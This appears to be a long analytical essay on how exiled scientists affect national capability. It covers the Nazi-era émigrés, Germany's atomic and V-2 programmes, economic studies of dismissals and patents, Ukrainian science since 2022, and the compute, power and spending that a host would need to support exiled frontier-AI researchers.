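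Some writers think the scientists also held back by choice. Gottstein (2016) argues in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project* that Heisenberg deliberately avoided a precise calculation, and was relieved when the government's decision spared him from having to build a bomb or refuse. This is possible, but it rests heavily on what Heisenberg and his friends said after the war. It also fits badly with the talk in which he had promoted the explosives to political leaders. Walker rejects the related story that Heisenberg visited Bohr in occupied Copenhagen in 1941 to arrange an international refusal to build bombs, and thinks Heisenberg hoped to learn how far the Americans had got.

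Germany was short of resources, particularly for a uranium bomb. At the 1940 exchange rate, a copy of Oak Ridge would have cost about 3 billion marks and a copy of Hanford about 1 billion. Popp and colleagues consider a copy of Oak Ridge completely out of reach, but they think a few plutonium bombs were just possible if Germany had begun a determined effort by about the middle of 1940. Even then, they rate the chance of success as very low because of air raids and the need to finish before the Allies reached German soil.

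If Germany had built an electromagnetic plant like the one at Oak Ridge, electricity would have been easier to find than labour, steel or safety from bombers. The Oak Ridge plant used 1.85 billion kilowatt-hours in its first 23 months, and Germany produced about 85 billion in 1943. A German plant using power at the same rate would have taken a little over 1 per cent of the country's annual output.

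These explanations are more convincing as successive causes than as alternatives. In 1940, when there was still time, nobody gave the authorities a convincing proposal, and they did not ask for one. By 1942 the scientists had a better idea of what a bomb would require, but Germany could no longer take on a programme that would need years. The loss of talent probably made a good proposal less likely in 1940, but it can't explain much of what happened in 1942, when even an excellent proposal would have come too late.

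Walker and Popp still disagree about how hard the scientists tried. Walker argues that they worked as hard as they could with what they had, even though the state never made the industrial effort. American scientists working on the bomb had little time for books, but Popp and colleagues point out that Heisenberg found time for one on cosmic rays, and that German journals published about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, many by members of the Uranium Club.

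A few émigrés noticed this during the war. Peierls read the German journals for British intelligence and concluded that Germany had no crash programme. In August 1942 he and Fuchs surveyed the latest papers and again found little to alarm them. They were unusually good at this work because they knew who mattered in German physics. But no responsible official could rely on their conclusions, because the Germans might have been publishing harmless papers as a deception.

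### The V-2

It is hard to blame scarcity alone for Germany's failure to build an atomic bomb, because Germany spent about 2 billion marks on the V-2 rocket, some 200 times what it spent on uranium. That was about $800 million, but the German economy was less than half the size of the American one, so the V-2 was about as heavy a burden on Germany as the Manhattan Project was on the United States. Popp and colleagues write that Speer backed the rocket only after the June 1942 meeting convinced him that an atomic bomb was hopeless.

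Speer had better reasons to choose the rocket than its results suggest. The army had been developing rockets since the early 1930s, so by 1942 it had engineers, test stands and a missile that was nearly ready to fly. The engineers could also improve the missile step by step, while uranium researchers had no prototype to work on. When rockets kept exploding as they fell back through the atmosphere, the team packed glass wool around the explosive, and about 70 per cent then reached the ground intact.

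Germany built the V-2 largely with the forced labour of about 60,000 concentration camp prisoners and other workers, about 20,000 of whom died. By the end they were producing more than 600 rockets a month, which were too inaccurate to hit anything much smaller than a city. The regime could therefore mobilise huge resources for a weapon once it had decided to, even one of little military use. But forced labour was less suited to solving the problems of a new design than to assembling an existing one.

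### German specialists after the war

The victors then competed for the scientists and engineers Germany had kept. The United States began recruiting in July 1945 under a programme later called Paperclip. *Physicists as reparations?* (Hagmann, 2023) reports that 642 specialists entered the country under this and related programmes by the end of 1952. The Soviet Union deported German specialists to work on its weapons, and Britain and France also recruited some.

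Most of these people had worked for the Nazi state, so they were not émigrés in the same sense as the refugees of the 1930s. Membership of the Nazi party did not disqualify them. The committees of 1933 had looked for distinguished scholars in danger, while American officials looked for useful skills and wanted to keep those skills from the Soviet Union. A secret American list of 1949 named Austrian citizens whose return to Austria "should be forestalled at all costs", including Meitner and Schrödinger, who had fled the Nazis.

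What the recruits achieved depended largely on which employers wanted them. Hans Ziegler, who had worked on fuses for the German army, became chief scientist of an American army laboratory and promoted solar cells for satellites. Editha Karl-Kroupa, an expert on radium chemistry, waited more than six months in a New York hotel while officials wrote to over 20 companies, until Monsanto hired her as an analytical chemist. In Germany, the physicist Werner Kliefoth complained in 1947 that dismantled factories could be rebuilt but lost scientists could not be replaced. The Manhattan Project suggests that, at least during a war, a country with scientists but without the necessary factories could be just as helpless.

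### How far the countries can be compared

Besides money, the hosts differed in timing, security and motive. Turkey hired its professors five years before the discovery of fission, and most of the Soviet arrests also came before it, so neither government could have known how important nuclear physicists would soon become. German bombers could reach Britain, Allied bombers could reach Germany, and Germany occupied Denmark in a day, while no enemy could attack Oak Ridge. Ireland and Turkey also lacked the motive of a war to win.

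The host countries also received different kinds of scientists. Few of those in Istanbul were nuclear physicists, and ambitious researchers tended to move on to countries with better laboratories. Comparing hosts therefore overstates the effect of a country's wealth, because rich countries attracted people who would have done well in many places.

Britain allows a fairer comparison, because it eventually built the bomb. In January 1947 the government secretly decided to make its own, after a 1946 American law had ended most cooperation. The country was nearly bankrupt, but its factories were no longer making weapons for a world war. It tested a plutonium bomb in October 1952, less than six years later. By then several of the best-known refugees had left the project, and Fuchs, who had headed its theoretical physics, was in prison. But Britain's scientists had gained experience at Los Alamos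 since 1941, and they knew that a bomb would work.

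## Measured losses in Germany and gains in the United States

Countries differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to show exactly what scientists contributed, so economists have compared university departments and fields of research, which are more alike and far more numerous. They found that Germany's losses lasted for decades and that American chemistry gained in the fields where émigrés worked. But they counted papers and patents, which are a poor guide to whether a country could build a bomb.

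### Dismissals compared with bombs

When a department loses good scientists in normal times, the cause is often something that also harms the people who stay, such as a cut in funding. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, avoided this problem by studying two shocks that came from outside the universities. The Nazis dismissed scientists because of their descent or politics, and Allied bombs later destroyed some university buildings and missed others. (The figure of 64 per cent for the dismissed physicists' share of citations comes from this study.)

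In a draft of the same study, Waldinger (2012) traced 5,716 scientists in 105 German and Austrian departments of physics, chemistry and mathematics at seven dates between 1926 and 1980. He measured each department's output by adding up its members' articles in leading journals over about five years around each date. The dismissals affected the departments very unevenly. Heidelberg lost 60 per cent of its mathematicians and nearly 10 per cent of its chemists, but none of its physicists. Waldinger could therefore check whether departments that lost people fell behind those that did not.

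He compiled the bombing damage from reports in university archives. Departments had often written these reports to obtain money for rebuilding, and may have exaggerated the damage. The Allies never listed universities as targets. In 1941 only about a fifth of British bombers got within five miles of their destination, and one raid on Karlsruhe and Stuttgart also hit 25 other cities. Luck largely determined whether a bomb destroyed the physics building or the chemistry building.

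Scientists in different subjects publish at different rates, so Waldinger expressed his results in standard deviations, which measure how widely figures spread around their average. If departments followed a bell-shaped distribution, one in the middle of a ranking of a hundred would drop about eight places after a fall of 0.2 standard deviations, and two places after a fall of 0.05.

Losing 10 per cent of its scientists, about one person in an average department, lowered a department's output by about 0.2 standard deviations. The gap remained in 1980, when the data end. Losing 10 per cent of its buildings lowered a department's output by about 0.05 standard deviations in 1950, and this gap had closed by 1961. By 1970 the bombed departments were doing slightly better than the others, perhaps because they had newer facilities, though the evidence for this is weak.

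Losing a scientist in the top 5 per cent did far more harm. It lowered a department's long-run output by 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations, enough to move it from the middle of the ranking to between about 75th and 95th place.

The comparison between losing scientists and losing buildings is inexact. A tenth of the scientists and a tenth of the buildings did not cost the same to replace, and the dismissed scientists were better than average, while the buildings were presumably ordinary. In 1950, the only date when both effects were visible, the difference between them was barely significant, since chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in ten if the effects were equal. Departments that were later bombed had been gaining on the rest during the 1930s, so the harm from bombing may have been somewhat greater than Waldinger's estimate.

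Waldinger also estimated that the dismissals reduced the affected departments' output in leading journals by 9,576 articles between 1933 and 1980, or about a third. He put the loss from bombing at 1,028 articles, or 5.7 per cent, from 1944 onwards. The figure for dismissals probably overstates the loss to German science as a whole, because Waldinger compared the affected departments with those that had kept their staff. A promising mathematician who turned down Göttingen for Tübingen, for example, would widen the gap between the two universities without any loss to the country.

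### Why Germany's losses lasted

German universities hired many new scientists after the war, so it is not obvious why dismissals in the 1930s still made a difference in 1980. Using data on German scientists from 1925 to 1938, Waldinger found that losing even very good colleagues in the same department had no effect on the productivity of the scientists who stayed. In an earlier version of this work, Waldinger found that professors depended much more on their co-authors, who often worked elsewhere.

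Doctoral students suffered when their departments lost professors. In *Quality matters* (2010), Waldinger compared students in mathematics departments that lost professors with students in departments that did not. He estimated that raising the quality of a department's professors by one standard deviation made a student 13 percentage points more likely to publish a dissertation in a leading journal and 10 percentage points more likely to become a full professor. According to Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010), students who lost highly cited supervisors suffered most.

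The departments also appointed weaker scientists afterwards. Waldinger considers this a main reason the losses lasted, since good scientists want to work where other good scientists are. The departments' smaller size explains only part of the decline.

If host countries gained in the same way, through students and later appointments, most of the benefit would have come slowly. A professor who reached Britain or America in 1933 could have trained a few doctoral students before the war began, but those students' own students would have started their careers in the 1950s. The émigrés' contribution to the war therefore depended mainly on their own work.

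### American chemistry patents

Gains are harder to measure than losses because immigrants tend to go where their field is already thriving. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014), in *German Jewish émigrés and US invention*, studied chemistry because chemists patent much of what they invent. Secrecy gives chemists little protection, since a rival can analyse a product to find out what is in it.

Germany had led the world in chemistry. Because Americans might have been catching up in every field where Germans were strong, the economists compared the émigrés' fields with those of other German chemists. They found 535 chemists who held teaching posts at German and Austrian universities. The Nazis had dismissed 93 of them, and 26 of those dismissed went on to work in the United States. The German and Austrian chemists had patents in 166 of the classes that the American patent office uses to sort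 inventions. In 60 of these classes, at least one patent belonged to an émigré to the United States.

The economists then counted patents by American inventors in each class, leaving out the émigrés' own. The averages come from Moser, Voena and Waldinger's 2013 draft of the study.

| Patent classes | American patents per class and year before 1933 | After 1933 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With émigré patents (60) | 149.3 | 287.3 | +138.0 |
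| With patents by other German chemists only (106) | 218.4 | 248.6 | +30.2 |

American patents in the émigré classes rose by about 108 a year more than in the other classes. Some of this difference had other causes. For example, the émigré classes were newer, and inventions may have been increasing there anyway. After the economists allowed for the age of each class and a few other influences, the difference fell to 75 patents a year, or 31 per cent of the average in the comparison classes.

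But the émigrés might have chosen fields that were about to grow in America. To address this, Moser and colleagues used as an instrumental variable the classes in which dismissed chemists had held patents before 1933, wherever those chemists later went. Nobody choosing a field in 1925 could have anticipated the American market after Hitler took power. Becker and colleagues later also used an instrument in their study of contacts among émigrés.

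American inventors took out 57.8 more patents a year in these classes after 1933 than in the others. Only some of the classes received an émigré, but a class in which a dismissed chemist had worked was 34 percentage points more likely to receive one. Dividing 57.8 by 0.34 gives an increase of about 170 patents a year, or 71 per cent, for each class that received an émigré.

Moser and colleagues think the 71 per cent may be closer to the truth, because antisemitism kept many émigrés out of the most promising American fields. DuPont rejected Carl Neuberg, often called the father of modern biochemistry, because he "looked" too Jewish. But the dismissals also weakened German chemistry in the same fields, and American companies may have entered those fields partly because they faced less competition. In that case, some of the increase would have happened even if no dismissed chemist had reached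 America.

The lower figure of 31 per cent is safer, though still uncertain. When the economists allowed for the trend in each class before 1933, the effect remained statistically significant over the whole period but lost significance in many individual years. Only 13 of the 26 émigrés took out an American patent, so the division into émigré and other fields depends on the work of very few people.

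### New inventors in the émigrés' fields

The increase in patenting came from inventors who were new to the émigrés' fields. American inventors already active before 1933 did not become more productive when émigrés joined their fields. About 35 per cent more inventors a year entered the patent classes in which émigrés worked than would otherwise be expected, and three-quarters of these extra entrants had never before patented in any of the 166 classes studied.

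Some of the new inventors worked directly with émigrés. Arnold Weissberger could not get a university post in Britain, where he was also deemed "unsuitable for industry". He went to Eastman Kodak in Rochester, New York, and patented photographic chemicals with an American colleague. Moser and colleagues found 47 people who shared a patent with an émigré. Together they had 8 patents before 1933 and 568 afterwards, mostly in émigré fields.

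It is less clear that American chemistry grew as a whole. Moser and colleagues take the large number of first-time inventors as a sign that it did. But these inventors might otherwise have gone into another branch of chemistry, and the number of inventors entering the comparison classes fell by about 7 per cent after 1933. NBER's *German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States* (2014), a summary of the research, attributes the increase to a change in which fields new scientists chose. The 31 per cent figure therefore applies to the émigrés' fields, and the gain to American invention in general was probably smaller.

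Patent data include almost no war work. Moser and colleagues left out the physicists, including those on the Manhattan Project, because they rarely patented their work and governments often classified it. A study based on patents would not count the memorandum by Frisch and Peierls or Bethe's calculations at Los Alamos.

The study is good evidence that the émigrés benefited the American economy, but most of the benefit came after the bomb had been built. The effect on American patents was greatest in the 1950s and early 1960s, and the patent office took more than three years on average to issue a patent.

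### Why factories could still be decisive

German science recovered quickly from the destruction of its buildings because people rebuilt them. German and Austrian universities had mostly finished the work by the end of the 1950s, and Bonn, Karlsruhe and Hannover required each student to contribute up to 1,000 hours of labour. Waldinger's result shows that a country can replace lecture halls and ordinary laboratories within about 15 years. Money and factories still decided which countries could make use of the émigrés, since Britain, for example, could not have waited that long for a uranium plant during the war.

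Waldinger's study also measures partial losses, while Turkey and Ireland had no nuclear industry at all. Losing some plant can reduce output far less than having none. In a purely illustrative model, a country's output is H^0.8 × K^0.2, where H is its scientists and K is its plant and equipment. Losing 10 per cent of the scientists lowers output by about 8 per cent, while losing 10 per cent of the plant lowers it by only 2 per cent, which is roughly the ratio Waldinger found. But losing 99 per cent of the plant lowers output by 60 per cent, and with no plant there is no output, however good the scientists are.

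The formula is too simple for real research, since a mathematician can do a lot with almost no equipment. It fits the production of uranium-235 much better, because nobody could make a kilogram of it without a separation plant. Waldinger cautions that science now relies much more on expensive equipment, such as particle accelerators, so his findings may not be a good guide to current policy.

Some equipment is hard to replace even when money is available. In *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production*, Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026) studied about a hundred fires, natural disasters and other unexpected events that damaged laboratories in Europe and North America. They matched 244 heads of damaged laboratories with 244 similar scientists elsewhere. On average, those with damaged laboratories published 16 per cent fewer papers afterwards, and their output showed no sign of recovery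 20 years later.

The lasting harm came from losing things the scientists had developed themselves. A fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz, in 2002 caused about $4 million in damage, but one of the scientists thought the worst loss was a set of genetic strains that had taken 14 years to develop. Scientists who lost only equipment they could buy again recovered within about two years. Scientists with older laboratories also tended to recover, often by moving to a new topic, perhaps because much of what they had lost was out of date.

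Baruffaldi and Gaessler explain why this does not contradict Waldinger's results. They followed individual scientists, while he followed departments, which can renovate or hire someone new. They also point out that the heads of older laboratories may have recovered for other reasons, such as seniority or better connections.

Experimental scientists who fled Germany usually had to leave their apparatus behind, which may have set some of them back. Theorists could start work again with paper and a library. This may be one reason theorists were so prominent among the émigrés who helped with the bomb, although the shortage of good theorists in America also mattered. Von Hippel, an experimenter, became useful to the radar effort only after several years at MIT, where he had a well-equipped laboratory.

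The plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford were even harder to replace than a scientist's own instruments. No supplier sold a barrier for uranium gas or a reactor that could make plutonium, so American companies had to develop both while building the factories. A host country without such companies could not have bought what it needed, even if it had the money.

### Soviet mathematicians in America

After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of its mathematicians emigrated, about 30 per cent of them to the United States, according to NBER's 2012 summary of research by Borjas and Doran. They brought valuable knowledge. Soviet mathematicians had worked in isolation for decades, and the authorities had opened their letters to colleagues abroad. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis called the visitors' arrival "fantastic" when it began.

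*The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) examined the effect on American mathematicians. Isolation had led Soviet and American mathematicians to specialise in different subjects. In the late 1980s Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American paper on the subject, but only 0.06 on statistics. American specialists in integral equations therefore faced many new competitors after 1991, while American statisticians faced very few.

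Americans whose work most resembled the Soviet émigrés' published less than expected from their earlier careers. They were less likely to write an outstanding paper, and the weaker ones more often moved to lower-ranked universities or stopped publishing. The émigrés' students did better than other students at the same universities, but students of Americans in the émigrés' fields did worse, and their losses outweighed the gains.

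The émigrés' own papers roughly made up for those the Americans did not write, and Borjas and Doran found no evidence that total output had greatly increased. They attribute this to competition for university posts and journal space, neither of which expanded much. If journal space was limited, total output could hardly have risen much however good the newcomers' ideas were, so the study may understate what American mathematics learned from them.

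The number of American chemistry patents was not fixed in this way. The patent office could issue as many as inventors earned, and companies could hire more chemists if their work was profitable. This probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. In both cases, established scientists did not benefit on average from the newcomers, but chemistry had room for new people to join them.

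A host that admits scientists without paying for more posts may therefore mostly replace some of its own scientists with foreign ones. It can still benefit if the newcomers know something that nobody else in the country does. But the people they displace will have good reason to object, as the British university teachers' union did in the 1930s. The Rockefeller Foundation eased this problem by paying half of a refugee's salary.

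The war almost completely removed competition for jobs between émigrés and Americans, at least in physics. The Radiation Laboratory and Los Alamos were new, grew quickly, and needed more good scientists than they could find, so an émigré who joined either project did not take anyone's job. If the United States had held research spending at its 1939 level, the same émigrés would have competed with American physicists for a few university posts, and would probably have added much less to the country's capability.

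### Ukrainian science since 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 again damaged laboratories and drove scientists abroad. In *War and Science in Ukraine* (2023), the economists Ganguli and Waldinger found that Ukrainian scientists published about 10 per cent fewer papers in 2022 than in 2021. At least 22 of the country's top 100 universities had suffered war damage, but their output fell no more than the others' did. Ganguli and Waldinger conclude that the decline came mainly from the war's effects on people. This agrees with Waldinger's work on Germany, but it is early evidence, because papers can take a year or more to appear, so many of those published in 2022 reported research from before the invasion.

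By early 2025, according to *Ukrainian contribution to particle physics* (2025), the war in Ukraine had damaged 1,443 buildings at 177 scientific institutions and 643 pieces of research equipment. If Baruffaldi and Gaessler are right, some of the scientists who used this equipment will not recover, even if Ukraine rebuilds the institutions quickly.

It is hard to establish how many scientists have left Ukraine. Ganguli and Waldinger looked for foreign addresses on the recent papers of 535 leading scientists and found them for 5.4 per cent. The Ukrainian science ministry estimated that 10 per cent of all researchers had left. *The publication activity and migration trends of Ukrainian scientists* (2024) cites a figure of about 18.5 per cent. Surveys may overstate the number if people abroad are more likely to reply, while addresses on papers miss anyone who has moved but still publishes under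 a Ukrainian affiliation.

Unlike Germany's government in 1933, Ukraine's wants its scientists to stay. It has forbidden most men between 18 and 60 to leave, so many scientists could not accept a post at a foreign university. Foreign hosts have also mostly offered short-term help. *Implications of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine for the international mobility* (2026) describes fellowships for temporary stays from American, European and German institutions. These are less useful for building a new career, but they make it easier to go home.

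Ganguli and Waldinger recommend more grants for scientists who remain in Ukraine, partly because few émigrés returned after earlier wars. After the Soviet collapse, the financier George Soros funded small grants to nearly 30,000 scientists, which persuaded some of them to stay in research. Emigration would strengthen a foreign host at Ukraine's expense, whereas the Allies were not concerned about the harm to Nazi Germany when its scientists left.

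In this respect Russia resembles Germany more than Ukraine does. *Frontlines and faultlines* (2026) finds that the number of scholars leaving Russia jumped by more in 2022 than the number leaving Ukraine, though Russia had far more scholars to begin with. Western governments have made little effort to recruit them. The Biden administration asked Congress to let Russians with advanced science degrees apply for visas without an American employer, but later dropped the idea. The European Union made travel harder for Russians in general, and many scientists and software developers went to Armenia, Azerbaijan or Turkey instead. Some scholars who were already working abroad have returned to Russia because of sanctions.

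A fall in published papers does not show that either country has weakened militarily. Ganguli and Waldinger mention signs that Ukraine is prioritizing war-related research, much of which will presumably stay secret. American physicists also published less about uranium from 1940, just as their work on it began to expand.

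## What a host would have to supply to exiled AI researchers

Unlike the émigré theorists of the 1930s, researchers who train frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, can do little without expensive equipment. They need specialised chips, often hundreds of thousands of them running together in data centres, and the electricity to power them. They also need huge amounts of text, code and other data, engineers to keep the machines working, and sponsors who will fund the work for years. Exiles could bring some of the engineering skill and much of the knowledge of how to prepare the data, but the host would have to supply the rest.

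### Chips, electricity and staff

Chips are the hardest of these to get. Stanford University's AI institute reports that the American company Nvidia accounts for over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, and that one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip (Stanford HAI, 2026). In May 2026 the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) judged that chip production was now limiting the growth of AI compute, because new factories take years to build. A host with the money might still have to wait behind existing customers for chips.

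Making its own chips would take a host even longer. China has a large electronics industry and strong reasons to replace American chips, yet Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, a leading Chinese maker, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks the resources behind AI.)

Data centres are faster to build than chip factories. The largest go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, but they need as much power as a city. San Diego, for example, uses about 800 megawatts. In November 2026 the site with the highest estimated capacity was New Carlisle, which Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates its capacity at about 1,037 megawatts, nearly four times Oak Ridge's average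 use in its peak month of 1945. Its lead over the next site, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, at 946 megawatts, is uncertain because only about 80 per cent of such estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Microsoft plans to have 2,263 megawatts at one site in Wisconsin in 2028.

A site's electricity supply is only a rough guide to how much computing it can do. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with 170 megawatts of electrical capacity, 18 per cent of Colossus 2's. Its Huawei chips give it only 7 per cent of Colossus 2's computing power, so it does well under half as much computing per megawatt.

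Experienced staff are also scarce. Fortune (2026) reports that relatively few researchers and engineers know how to train and improve frontier models. Exiles from that group would be very valuable to a host that had somewhere for them to work.

### Where the compute is

According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing performance in March 2025 and China had about 15 per cent. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. The lower figure for China does not show that its share fell, because the first estimate covers known supercomputers and the second comes largely from customs records.

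All figures for China are doubtful. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own Chinese data as a lower bound. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of about 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be roughly a third of the country's compute.

On the October estimate, all other countries together received about 18 per cent. In Epoch AI's May 2025 comparison, Germany, Japan and France had only marginal shares, although they have long been strong in other kinds of supercomputing. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes Europe will have around 5 per cent in 2031.

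Researchers can rent computing over the internet, so a host does not need to have the machines on its own soil. But five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. A host that rented from them would depend on companies that have to obey the US government.

### The spending as a share of national output

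Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their combined full-year forecasts at $720 billion to $740 billion. Most of the money goes on chips and data centres, though Amazon also builds warehouses. According to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026), Bank of America thinks the largest data-centre companies could spend as much as $1,163 billion in 2027.

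The middle of the range for 2026, $730 billion, is 2.4 per cent of American output, which is about $31 trillion a year. Epoch AI calculates that investment in AI infrastructure was 1.4 per cent of American output in the first quarter of 2026. Its figure is probably lower because the companies also build abroad and spent less in the first quarter than later in the year. Even 1.4 per cent is more than three times the Manhattan Project's share in 1944.

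The four companies' total is more than a host would need, because they serve customers worldwide and, as Epoch AI points out, the leading AI developers use only part of the world's AI compute. A single large site is a fairer comparison. The Horinger data centre cost an estimated $6.4 billion for 170 megawatts, or about $38 million per megawatt. At that price, a site as large as New Carlisle would cost roughly $39 billion, though American chips may cost more or less for the same power. The table compares both sums with rounded figures for national output in 2025.

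| Economy | Annual output ($ billion) | $730 billion as a share | One $39 billion site as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 31,000 | 2.4% | 0.1% |
| European Union | 21,000 | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| China | 19,000 | 3.8% | 0.2% |
| Germany | 5,000 | 15% | 0.8% |
| Japan | 4,300 | 17% | 0.9% |
| United Kingdom | 4,000 | 18% | 1.0% |
| Turkey | 1,600 | 46% | 2.4% |

Only China and the European Union have economies large enough to match the American companies' spending without something like wartime sacrifice, and the EU could do so only if its 27 governments agreed. Germany, Japan or Britain could pay for one very large site and spread the cost over several years.

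One site would not keep a host at the frontier for long. The record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If that continued, a data centre that equalled the largest in the world would have a quarter of the record capacity 20 months later. Epoch AI's *AI chips* finds that the total computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles every nine months, so a host that bought the same amount of computing power every year would get a shrinking share of what was sold.

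The spending strains even the richest companies. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Google, Meta and Amazon had a combined negative cash flow after investment of about $45 billion in the third quarter. They can borrow because investors expect their large existing businesses to repay the loans.

Few other countries have companies like these, so in most host states taxpayers would have to take the risk. China does this to some extent. Private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to an April article in Fortune (2026). The Chinese figure probably understates the country's spending, because the government also channels money through state funds (The Next Web, 2026).

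### Whether talent can replace compute

Exiles would be worth most to a host with little compute if good ideas could replace chips. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. If researchers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to compute, a lab that wants to keep its costs down will use more compute per researcher, and the elasticity is the percentage increase in compute per researcher.

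If the elasticity is above 1, researchers and compute are substitutes, and a lab that is short of one can compensate with more of the other. If it is below 1, they are complements, and a severe shortage of either holds back the whole lab. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) assumes an elasticity of 1 in its main model, as does the simple formula applied earlier to Germany's scientists and buildings.

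In a hypothetical case, a leading lab has 100 researchers, 100 units of compute and a research output of 100. A group of exiles also has 100 researchers but only 1 unit of compute.

With an elasticity of 2 and equal weight on both inputs, output is the square of the average of the inputs' square roots. With a hundredth of the leading lab's compute, the exiles produce ((10 + 1) / 2)² ≈ 30, nearly a third of the lab's output. They could catch up by expanding to 361 researchers, since ((19 + 1) / 2)² = 100.

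If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute is 0.5, output is 2 / (1/researchers + 1/compute). With 100 researchers and 1 unit of compute, the exiles now produce just under 2. Recruiting a million more researchers without adding compute would not get them above 2.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing and research staff, using data from 2014 to 2024 on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek. They compared each lab's compute per employee with the ratio of wages to computing prices. Computing became much cheaper relative to staff, and the labs bought so much more of it that the estimate came out at 2.58. An elasticity that high would help exiles, because their labor could partly make up for a shortage of computing.

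But the labs' models had also grown enormously. If researchers have to test their ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, each test costs more as the models grow, even while chips get cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu measured compute by the number of such tests a lab could run, they got an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the lab can also run more tests.

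Whitfill and Wu put the standard errors at 0.66 for the first estimate and 0.42 for the second, after allowing for uncertainty in the data. Even an error of twice that size would leave the first estimate above 1 and the second below 1, so the disagreement is mainly about which model is right. The first estimate uses better data, but adding the size of the labs' models to the calculation changed the result completely, which should not have happened if raw compute were all that mattered.

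Neither figure is secure, because Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations from four companies, and their headcounts include staff who do no research. They also had no direct figures for each lab's research compute, so they used a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024 and assumed that every lab in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. In the second model, this amounts to assuming that the number of large tests never changed, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong. A later theoretical paper, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), still treats a strong dependence on experimental compute as only a possibility.

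The second model seems to better describe a lab that wants to lead the field, but small experiments could make it less discouraging. If tests at a thousandth of full size reliably predict what will happen at full size, a lab can try a thousand ideas with the compute that one full-size test would take. People learn to judge which small results will hold at full size by working at a lab that trains large models, and exiles could bring this tacit knowledge with them. They would still need a great deal of compute to train the final model.

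### Capable models from less compute

Some recent models suggest that skill can save a lot of compute. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, has nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) than Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo achieves comparable results on several benchmarks, and credits careful work on its training data, such as removing duplicates and poor material. Researchers could do much of that work in any country with a modest computer centre.

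DeepSeek is the better-known case. Its R1 model briefly matched the best American model in February 2025, according to Stanford HAI (2026), and in March 2026 Anthropic's best model led the best Chinese model by 2.7 per cent. China achieved this with far less compute than the United States.

These examples are encouraging for mid-sized hosts, but less so for poor ones. China has more AI compute than any country except the United States, so DeepSeek does not show what researchers could do in a country with almost none. Developing a small model can also take more compute than its size suggests, because the work includes failed experiments and sometimes the use of larger models to prepare data. A small model that matches a large one on several benchmarks can still be worse at long or unfamiliar tasks.

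Efficient methods also help rivals who learn of them. Whitfill and Wu point out that a better algorithm makes training compute and research compute go further in the same proportion. If exiles found a way to train a model with a tenth of the compute and their former country copied it, that country could train ten times as many such models with the compute it already had. The host would keep its advantage only while the method stayed secret, and the exiles' former colleagues would already know any method the exiles had used at home.

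A host that wanted a good model for its own industry, or for one military purpose, could therefore get a lot from exiles without matching the largest companies. Keeping up with the most capable systems would be much harder.

### Where AI researchers work and move

*Mapping AI's Talent Pipeline*, a summary of an earlier survey by the research group MacroPolo, reports that most top AI researchers started out in China but that the United States was their main destination. ThePrint's *India leads in AI talent, but also brain drain & anxiety* (2026) says that India now sends more AI researchers abroad than any other country. Switzerland has the most AI researchers and developers per head.

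The consultancy BCG (2025) estimated that the United States had 488,000 AI workers in 2025, after a net inflow of 32,000 from abroad over three years. Very few of these people can train a frontier model, so the total is a poor guide to the group a host would most want to attract.

Stanford HAI finds that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, and by 80 per cent in the last year. The country still has by far the most AI researchers, and more enter than leave, so its situation is very different from the departure of scientists from Germany in 1933.

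Industry pay makes it hard for universities anywhere to compete for AI researchers. *Attention and Money Is All You Need* followed 42,000 AI researchers in American employment records over two decades. It found that the top 1 per cent of publishing scientists in industry earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, a gap that has grown fivefold since 2001. Younger and foreign-born researchers have increasingly chosen industry.

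Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that, besides money, top researchers care deeply about access to compute and the freedom to work in their own way. People in danger would probably settle for less, as the émigrés of the 1930s did. But those with a choice of hosts would have good reason to prefer the one with the most compute, which would concentrate talent further, much as American laboratories drew physicists away from Istanbul.

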